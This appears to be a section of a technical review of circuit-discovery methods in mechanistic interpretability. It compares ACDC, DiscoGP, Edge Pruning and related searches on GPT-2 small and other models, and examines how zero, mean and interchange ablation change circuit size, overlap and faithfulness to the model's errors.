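In Yu and colleagues' comparison, only DiscoGP was tested with the same replacement it had used in its search. ACDC had searched with interchange but was tested with zeros, so its failure could come from that change, from its greedy search, or from both.

Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with each replacement, using the same threshold of 0.00398 and shuffling the order in which it tests the heads within a layer. They also ran Edge Pruning and DiscoGP several times each. These are the averages:

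| Search | Replacement | Edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Interchange | 353 | 90.75% |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the answer | Interchange | 320 | 98.65% |
| Edge Pruning, trained on KL divergence | Interchange | 499 | 96.95% |
| ACDC | Zero | 2,195 | 87.50% |
| DiscoGP | Zero | 987 | 99.95% |

Chen and colleagues list one replacement for each ACDC result and presumably used it in both the search and the test. This isn't certain, because they score with zeros unless they say otherwise. But it seems unlikely that they scored the interchange circuits with zeros, since 353 edges would then have reached 90.75% in the kind of test where Yu and colleagues' ACDC circuit, with more than twice as many edges, got 51.6%.

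When the search and the test both use zeros, ACDC reaches 87.5% instead of 51.6%, so the mismatch between search and test probably explains a good part of its failure in Yu and colleagues' test. It's impossible to say how much, because the circuit also grew from about 800 edges to 2,195, and the test is easier for a larger circuit to pass.

Comparisons that use the same replacement for both methods show the weakness of ACDC's greedy search separately. With zeros, DiscoGP scored 12 points higher than ACDC with less than half the edges. With interchange, Edge Pruning scored 8 points higher than ACDC with slightly fewer edges, but it was optimised for the right answer, whereas ACDC is designed to match the full model's probabilities. Edge Pruning also beat ACDC when it was optimised for KL divergence, but it kept about 40% more edges.

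Two more experiments would properly separate the causes. One is to run ACDC with zero ablation until only about 800 edges remain, then score that circuit with zero ablation. The other is to score DiscoGP's circuits with interchange ablation, which would show whether the opposite mismatch hurts their scores.

At the same threshold, ACDC kept six times as many edges when it replaced activations with zeros as when it used interchange. This fits the earlier finding that zeroing a component usually does more damage than patching it, since greater damage puts more edges above the threshold. The larger circuits also varied more across the shuffled orders. Of the 608 edges that appeared in any interchange circuit, 174 appeared in all of them, compared with 302 of 6,951 for the zero circuits.

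### A three-edge circuit that passes with zeros

Passing a test with zeros shows that a circuit can do the task alone, but the circuit may do it in a way that the full model doesn't. Chen and colleagues took the edges that many of their IOI circuits shared and kept shrinking the set. With 11 edges it still scored over 90%. They then searched exhaustively for the smallest subset that worked and found one with three edges, which scored 86.7%:

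1. from the embedding to the first MLP
2. from the first MLP to the value input of head 10.7
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

Head 10.7 can solve the task alone, even though it is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads, which work against the right answer in the full model. This is probably because zeroing the edges into its query and key leaves it unable to distinguish positions, so it spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. The repeated name occurs twice and the other name once, so the head lowers the repeated name's score about twice as much, leaving the other name, the right answer, with the higher score.

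If this is right, the circuit solves IOI by counting names, using a head that has the opposite effect when the model runs normally. The circuit would also be unlikely to produce "Mary" as the next word, because it lowers the logits of both names. As in the toy model with two heads, two-name accuracy doesn't measure this.

Removing the three edges from the full model left it with an accuracy of 31.3%. Chance is 50% with two names, so the model without these edges tends to choose the wrong name, although Chen and colleagues describe the result as close to chance.

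### Benchmarks and tests with several replacements

The MIB benchmark avoids some of these problems by using fixed counterfactuals. It also scores circuits at a series of sizes, so no method benefits from a conveniently chosen size. But a circuit found with zero ablation would have the same kind of mismatch on MIB that ACDC had in Yu and colleagues' test.

Seth and colleagues warn that changing what replaces the switched-off components can reverse the ranking of search methods, and their library reports six checks on a circuit instead of one score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a reversal in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, where they score four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with three replacements, including the optimal constants that Li and Janson introduced. A score of 1 means that the circuit's average margin between the right and wrong names equals the full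 model's, and 0 means that the circuit does no better than the model with everything switched off.

| IOI circuit | Mean | Interchange | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning's circuits match the full model almost perfectly under interchange ablation, which Edge Pruning also used in its search, and rank first of the four. Under mean ablation, they overshoot the full model by nearly half and rank last. Wang and colleagues' circuit ranks second under mean ablation and last under interchange ablation.

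EAP-IG and Edge Pruning have a built-in advantage in the interchange column, because Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest circuits from these methods that reached 0.85 with interchange on separate prompts. The 26-head circuit keeps all the MLPs running, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

Means can give a higher or lower score than interchange, even for circuits for the same task. All four IOI circuits scored higher with means. On the docstring task, an ACDC circuit of 129 edges scored 0.729 with means and 0.918 with interchange, and an EAP-IG circuit of 500 edges scored 0.651 with means and 0.842 with interchange. But the eight-head docstring circuit that researchers had worked out by hand scored higher with means (1.017) than with interchange (0.765).

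Senthil Kumar reports the most abrupt failures. He found circuits for the docstring task with interchange, then replaced the removed edges with mean activations. Accuracy fell to 0.00 for a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B. A 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. His method trains the adapter while corrupted activations fill the removed edges, so the adapted weights may have come to depend on those activations. That can't be the whole explanation, because circuits in the unmodified models were similarly sensitive when a comparable share of the edges was removed.

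He uses interchange throughout the main experiments and doesn't claim that his circuits would work with everything else at zero.

### Whether circuits repeat the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains how a model chooses an answer should also be wrong where the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 IOI test prompts, and GPT-2 small got only 884 of them wrong, so an average score is barely affected by how a circuit does on those 884. They therefore measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model, separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong.

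| IOI circuit | Model right: mean | Model right: interchange | Model wrong: mean | Model wrong: interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.5% | 91.2% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 91.5% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 97.8% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 93.7% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

When the activations of everything outside the circuit are replaced with their means, Wang and colleagues' circuit picks the right name in about 85% of the cases where the full model picks the wrong one. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit repeats only about 15% of the model's mistakes, so it does not describe the model accurately.

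The circuits repeat some of the model's errors. Wang and colleagues' circuit chooses the wrong name on 15.2% of the prompts that the model gets wrong, compared with about 0.5% of those it gets right. Interchange raises the share of repeated mistakes for every circuit, but it also makes every circuit wrong more often where the model is right, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the circuits being less accurate.

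Mistakes could also be harder for a circuit to reproduce because the model only slightly favours the wrong answer, so a small disturbance can change it. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that the model had favoured by an equally small margin. On IOI, every circuit still matched the mistakes less often. That gap disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of difficult science questions, where a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 54.9% of the model's wrong answers and 46.7% of the equally uncertain right ones.

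Weighting mistakes more heavily in ACDC's objective helped only partly. When they made up half of the total weight, with mean ablation, the circuit repeated 37.0% of the model's mistakes on IOI, up from 9.3%, but its agreement with the model on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Adding heads worked better. Zhang and colleagues started from Wang and colleagues' circuit and let a search add heads at particular token positions, again with means for everything left out. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 mistakes, the results were:

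| Circuit | Mistakes repeated | Agreement on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| With 63 head positions added | 75.1% | 98.93% |
| With a constant bias towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.93% |

Random additions of the same structure reached a median of only 29.3%, so the choice of heads mattered. The chosen additions also helped with interchange, raising the share of repeated mistakes from 40.9% to 60.9%.

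The object in the sentence shouldn't matter for IOI, but it affects which name GPT-2 small chooses. This influence was part of what the original circuit lacked. The larger circuit repeated 137 mistakes that the original circuit had not. In 107 of them, it gave the right name when the added heads received information about "snack" instead of the real object, such as "bone". A mean over many sentences averages out the particular object, so a test with means removes this influence wherever it passes through heads outside the circuit.

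A circuit that gives the right answer where the full model fails can still help predict the failure, because its margin may be smaller there. Senthil Kumar tested this on 11 combinations of task and model. For each, he calculated the probability that the circuit's margin would be smaller on a randomly chosen input the original model got wrong than on a randomly chosen input it got right. Guessing would give 0.5. The median was 0.894 for his circuits and 0.645 for circuits of the same size in unmodified models. When he let the circuits in unmodified models keep as many edges as they needed to do the task, their median rose to 0.981, but they then had between 1.3 and 500 times as many edges as his.

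## Which components each kind of knockout calls important

A search can return different lists of components depending on whether it replaces removed edges with corrupted activations or with zeros. In GPT-2 small, it is hard to tell whether either list is wrong because nobody knows the model's full algorithm. The question is easier to study in a compiled model, because the person who wrote its program knows what every part does.

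### A position signal that never varies

Miller and colleagues examined a small compiled model that Conmy and colleagues had used to test ACDC. It reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

The model uses only one MLP and one attention head. The MLP marks the letters that are "x", and the head averages these marks over the letters so far. To tell which letters to include, the head needs their positions, which it gets through an edge directly from the input.

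| Edge | Useful content | Needed under interchange | Needed under zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP | the letters | yes | yes |
| MLP to head | which letters are "x" | yes | yes |
| Head to output | the share so far | yes | yes |
| Input to head | positions | no | yes |

The third letter is in position 3 in every sequence, so a corrupted sequence supplies the same positions as the clean one. A search that uses interchange can therefore remove the last edge without changing the output. Zeroing the edge removes the position information. If the head then averaged evenly over the whole sequence, it would output 0.4 everywhere, which is right only for the last letter.

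Mean ablation could give either result, depending on how the mean is computed. A separate mean for each position would preserve the position signal in full, but a single mean over all positions would destroy that signal by giving the head the same vector at every position.

Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the correct circuit because the model needs it under zeroing, so their interchange searches were penalized for leaving it out. This helps explain why ACDC recovered the compiled circuits perfectly with zeros and poorly with interchange. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under interchange as the reference, ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scores all recovered it perfectly. The same happened with a second compiled model, which reverses a sequence.

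Miller and colleagues also made subnetwork probing and head importance scores rate edges. Conmy and colleagues' versions had rated whole nodes, then kept every edge between two important nodes, even if that edge did nothing. This change didn't affect ACDC, which already tested edges, so ACDC's improvement is the clearest evidence that the reference circuit was the problem.

The same mismatch can distort any benchmark that grades a search by its overlap with a published circuit.

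### The question behind each replacement

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit, because "the ablation partly determines the task". In the letter-counting model, the researcher has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. In IOI, the researcher has to decide whether the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next, like head B in the earlier toy model. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating with zeros to include it, and with means to take it as given.

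The advice about means assumes an average over sentences like those in the task. If the average is over general text instead, as in the work on weight-sparse transformers, the circuit itself has to supply the signal for a name. That average still includes whatever a component writes on all text, which setting the component's output to zero would remove.

Interchange can be a harder test than means, because the corrupted prompt often has its own answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia-2.8B. When they replaced everything in the model with means, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they used activations from an athlete in another sport, it scored 0%. With the circuit left intact and the rest of the model replaced,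 the score was also 0% with interchange, but far higher with means. The circuit could produce the right sport when the rest of the model favored none, but not when the rest contained evidence for a different one. The researchers who found the circuit wanted only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the 0% does not refute their claim.

The replacements can be matched to questions roughly as follows:

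| Question | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| Which parts distinguish this prompt from a near copy with another answer? | Activations from that near copy |
| How does the model choose the answer, given this kind of sentence? | Means over sentences of the same kind |
| What does the task need beyond what the model does on all text? | Means over general text |
| Which parts could give the answer with nothing else in place? | Zeros |

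Even when a researcher has good reason to ask what a circuit can do alone, zeroing may make the circuit's components behave in ways that they never do in the intact model. One of the IOI circuits below appears to be an example.

### Early and late layers in the IOI circuit

Yu and colleagues compared two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small layer by layer, one that DiscoGP found using zero ablation and one that ACDC found using interchange ablation. They treat ACDC's circuit as equivalent to the one Wang and colleagues worked out by hand.

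DiscoGP kept every MLP and more of the heads in the early layers, but left out many of the middle and late heads that ACDC kept. Its circuit had 19.0% of the nodes, compared with 28.8% for ACDC's, but slightly more edges.

Yu and colleagues argue that patching missed components the model needs. To support this, they removed each circuit's heads from the model one layer at a time. In most layers, accuracy fell further when they removed DiscoGP's heads than when they removed the heads found by patching, and the difference was largest in the early layers.

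The design of the test may explain part of this difference. DiscoGP kept more early heads than ACDC, so removing its heads took more away from the early layers. If the test removed heads by zeroing them, as in the rest of the work, it also favoured DiscoGP, which chose its heads for their importance under zeroing.

The other possibility is that researchers using patching excluded general processing on purpose. Wang and colleagues clearly did so for MLPs, since they decided to search only among heads before they knocked anything out. The absence of MLPs from their circuit is therefore not evidence that patching overlooks them.

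The early heads are harder to interpret. Patching can find early heads whose output depends on the difference between the prompts, such as heads 0.1, 2.2, 3.0 and 4.11 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. But interchange excludes an early head that does the same thing on both prompts, however much the later layers rely on it, while zeroing would keep it.

One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to replace each early head's output in DiscoGP's circuit with its mean over ordinary text. If the circuit still predicted the right name, the heads would only have been supplying constants, and an interchange search would have correctly left them out. If accuracy fell, the heads would probably be carrying information about the particular prompt, which would support Yu and colleagues' explanation.

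Comparing ACDC's own circuits under the two replacements, layer by layer, would separate the effect of the replacement from that of the search method.

### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

The same method, using the same replacement, can find two circuits for the same task with very different components. Chen and colleagues looked for such pairs, mainly among sheaves, Yu and colleagues' name for circuits that can perform a task with everything else set to zero.

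They first ran DiscoGP to find one circuit, R. They then ran it again with an extra penalty for choosing the same edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{overlap} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here E is the set of all edges in the model, and σ(l_e) is the probability that the new circuit keeps edge e. The second search still had to find a circuit with few edges that could perform the task and whose complement could not, but it now also discouraged overlap with R.

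On IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both predicted the right name on every prompt, and removing either one from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%. The two circuits shared only 96 edges. Chen and colleagues measure overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit, which here is 96 out of 2,351, or 4.1%. They found similar pairs for every task they tried, with overlaps of 4.1 to 11.0%.

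They describe such overlaps as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%, and the IOI circuits share about twice that many. This is still very few for two circuits that supposedly describe the same mechanism.

The overlap between nodes was much higher, at 64.2%, but most of it is due to the circuits' size. They use 67.7% and 73.0% of all nodes, and random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. A researcher who compares only the lists of components would therefore overestimate how similar the circuits are.

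Even with the same penalty, two DiscoGP runs that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 18.5% on IOI. Repeated runs of patching-based searches also disagreed. The table shows how many edges appeared in every run of a search and how many appeared in at least one.

| Search on IOI | Replacement | In every run | In any run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Interchange | 174 | 608 | 28.6% |
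| Edge Pruning, trained on KL divergence | Interchange | 226 | 787 | 28.7% |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the answer | Interchange | 35 | 644 | 5.4% |
| ACDC | Zero | 302 | 6,951 | 4.3% |
| DiscoGP, 20 runs | Zero | 20 | 6,560 | 0.3% |
| DiscoGP with the overlap penalty, 20 runs | Zero | 11 | 7,382 | 0.15% |

The share falls as researchers add runs, so DiscoGP's low figures partly reflect its 20 runs. The two Edge Pruning rows show that membership depends on more than the replacement. Both use interchange, but the runs agreed much more when the search had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues suggest that this objective makes the search keep edges that preserve the model's overall output, including edges with no role in choosing the name.

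Edge attribution patching uses no random numbers, so the researchers varied the names in the prompts instead. The names shouldn't matter to the task, but changing them changed which edges the method selected. The resulting circuits overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges.

The results suggest that the 20 DiscoGP circuits share a small common core, although Chen and colleagues conclude that they do not. With the penalty, the number of edges shared by every circuit so far had fallen to 11 by the sixteenth run, and it stayed at 11 for the last four. If each run had chosen 3% of the edges at random, the chance of even one edge appearing in all 20 circuits would be practically zero.

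They also give a mathematical argument that low-overlap circuits should be common:

1. Assume that each edge changes the logits by a fixed amount, and that these amounts add up.
2. A model with many edges has an enormous number of possible circuits.
3. If we round the logits to a limited number of levels, there are fewer possible outputs than circuits, so two different circuits must give almost the same output.
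4. With enough circuits for each possible output, some of these pairs will have few edges in common.
5. If the full model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin, small differences in the logits don't change the answer.

The third step shows only that two circuits agree with each other. The proof assumes that they agree with the full model too. It also allows only one edge for each head and MLP, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which gives about 10^47 possible circuits. That is fewer than the possible combinations of logits for two names on 24 prompts, even if each logit had only ten distinguishable levels. The repeated searches are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

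### A suppressing head that solves the task

Chen and colleagues started from the 11 shared edges and reached the three-edge circuit described in the previous section, which runs from the embedding through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. Patching head 10.7 in the full model raises the logit difference, so the head looks harmful under patching, although it looks nearly sufficient under zeroing.

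The reason is probably that zeroing makes the head spread its attention evenly, as the previous section suggested. This is an inference from the circuit's structure, and Chen and colleagues do not test it. With no input to its query and key, the head computes both from its biases alone, so each is the same at every position. Every query-key comparison then gives the same score, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. At the last of T tokens, the head gives each token a weight of 1/T.

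Suppose that full attention to a name would make the head lower that name's logit by c. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. The head changes their logits by −2c_John/T and −c_Mary/T, which gives a logit difference of

$$\frac{2c_{John} - c_{Mary}}{T}$$

If the head suppresses both names equally strongly, this is c/T, which favours "Mary". With 14 tokens the advantage is only c/14, but two-name accuracy depends only on which logit is higher.

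If this explanation is right, then, ignoring any other preference between the names, the circuit should choose wrongly when "John" is the repeated name and c_Mary is more than twice c_John. It should still choose correctly for the same pair when "Mary" is repeated, so its errors should cluster in particular pairs of names. The circuit should also have almost no basis for a choice when both names occur twice, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary found a drink and John gave it to".

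The circuit's success depends on an attention pattern that zeroing creates. Interchange would fill the query and key inputs with activations from the corrupted prompt, so the head would attend to particular tokens much as it does in a normal run. It would not produce this counting mechanism.

Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. As evidence, they removed the edges from the full model in every combination:

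| Core edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the circuit's structure. The three edges form a chain, so removing any one breaks the path, and removing another should usually add little. Without the edge from head 10.7 to the output, accuracy is 99.8%, and the head can affect the answer only through the few components after it. Yet also cutting one input to this head's values supposedly lowers accuracy to 31.6%.

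Removing the first edge cuts the embedding off from the first MLP, but accuracy stays at 99.9%. This is also surprising, because Wang and colleagues found that knocking out this MLP made the model prefer the wrong name.

It is also unclear where the edges were removed, because the table's caption places the removals in the full model, while the accompanying text places them within the three-edge circuit. Removing any edge within the circuit would cut the only path from the prompt to the output, so accuracy would have to fall to chance. An error in the masks or the labels could explain the pattern, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before relying on the result.

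Other results suggest that the three edges do matter to DiscoGP's circuits. Removing all three from the IOI circuits that DiscoGP had found with the overlap penalty lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues barred DiscoGP from using these edges, it could not find a circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

It did find accurate circuits without the three edges when they split IOI by the order of the names and searched each half separately. They take this as further evidence that the core is dispensable, but the split also makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in the sentence in one half and always the second in the other, so a circuit for either half can succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice. These circuits therefore don't show that the model can do without the core when both orders are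 mixed.

### Different edges with the same function

Chen and colleagues interpret low overlap as evidence that a model has many different mechanisms for one task. The 2026 paper *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* challenges the inference that different edges mean different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied copying, where the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the tokens were in the model's training data.

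One study used ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It ran three searches per model for each of four token-frequency bands, and three more on a control set of mixed frequencies, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. Comparing only their edges would suggest that the models copy rare and common words differently.

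Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the circuits do:

- They ran the circuits on tokens from the other bands. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands too.
- They kept only the edges that most bands had in common. In every model above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- They exchanged internal activations between prompts from different bands. The model could use the activations from one band in place of those from another.

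They attribute the differences in edges to redundancy, since small differences between prompts can change which of several equivalent edges a greedy search keeps. Repeated searches within one band also gave different edges but the same function.

To check that their tests could detect a difference if there was one, they also trained small models on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model should copy a token from the prompt; after another, it should ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Direct knockouts in six of these models confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same series of tests detected differences in both edges and function. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave much the same result as copying.

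The tests could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model. They also could not detect different mechanisms at particular token positions or for particular features within a component.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also saw the differences between circuits only when they tested the exact edges that ACDC had chosen. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including those the search had rejected. Adding these edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid differences in what the chosen edges could do.

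These results suggest that the low-overlap IOI circuits may combine a small shared core with interchangeable supporting edges, since the 11 edges common to all of them reach over 90% accuracy alone. Moving activations between two such circuits, or testing both on prompts where counting names gives the wrong answer, would show whether they compute the same thing. Even if they do, that wouldn't show that the full model uses the same method, because all these circuits were found using zero ablation.

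Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two tasks share a mechanism. Yu and colleagues compared DiscoGP circuits for several kinds of grammatical agreement and concluded that similar tasks have similar circuits. Their evidence was edge overlaps of 14.9 to 21.1%. Chen and colleagues later measured the overlap between two DiscoGP runs on a single task:

| Comparison | Edge overlap |
|---|---|
| Pronoun gender and pronoun number | 18.3% |
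| Pronoun gender, two runs | 21.0% |
| Pronoun number, two runs | 21.1% |
| Regular and irregular nouns after "this" or "these" | 21.1% |
| Regular nouns, two runs | 22.8% |
| Irregular nouns, two runs | 19.7% |

Circuits for two related tasks overlap about as much as two circuits for the same task. This could mean that the tasks share a mechanism, but a single pair of circuits can't show this because the method's results vary so much. The two works may also have used different settings, so their overlaps can only be compared roughly.

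How researchers measure overlap between circuits can matter as much as how they find the circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models appeared to share most of their important heads, but the overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance.

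Much of the overlap between the two models' top heads came from how Sheng and Fu broke ties. They took the ten highest-scoring heads from each model, but many heads had equal scores. If the same 20 heads are tied for ten places in both models, a rule that always takes the lowest-numbered heads will choose the same ten both times, while two random choices will share only five on average. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

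They also tested whether a difference between circuits affects behaviour. Some of their proofs need one rule, and others combine several. In the sparse model, they knocked out the components that were in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs and mostly held up on the single-rule ones, so in this case the extra components did have a distinct function.
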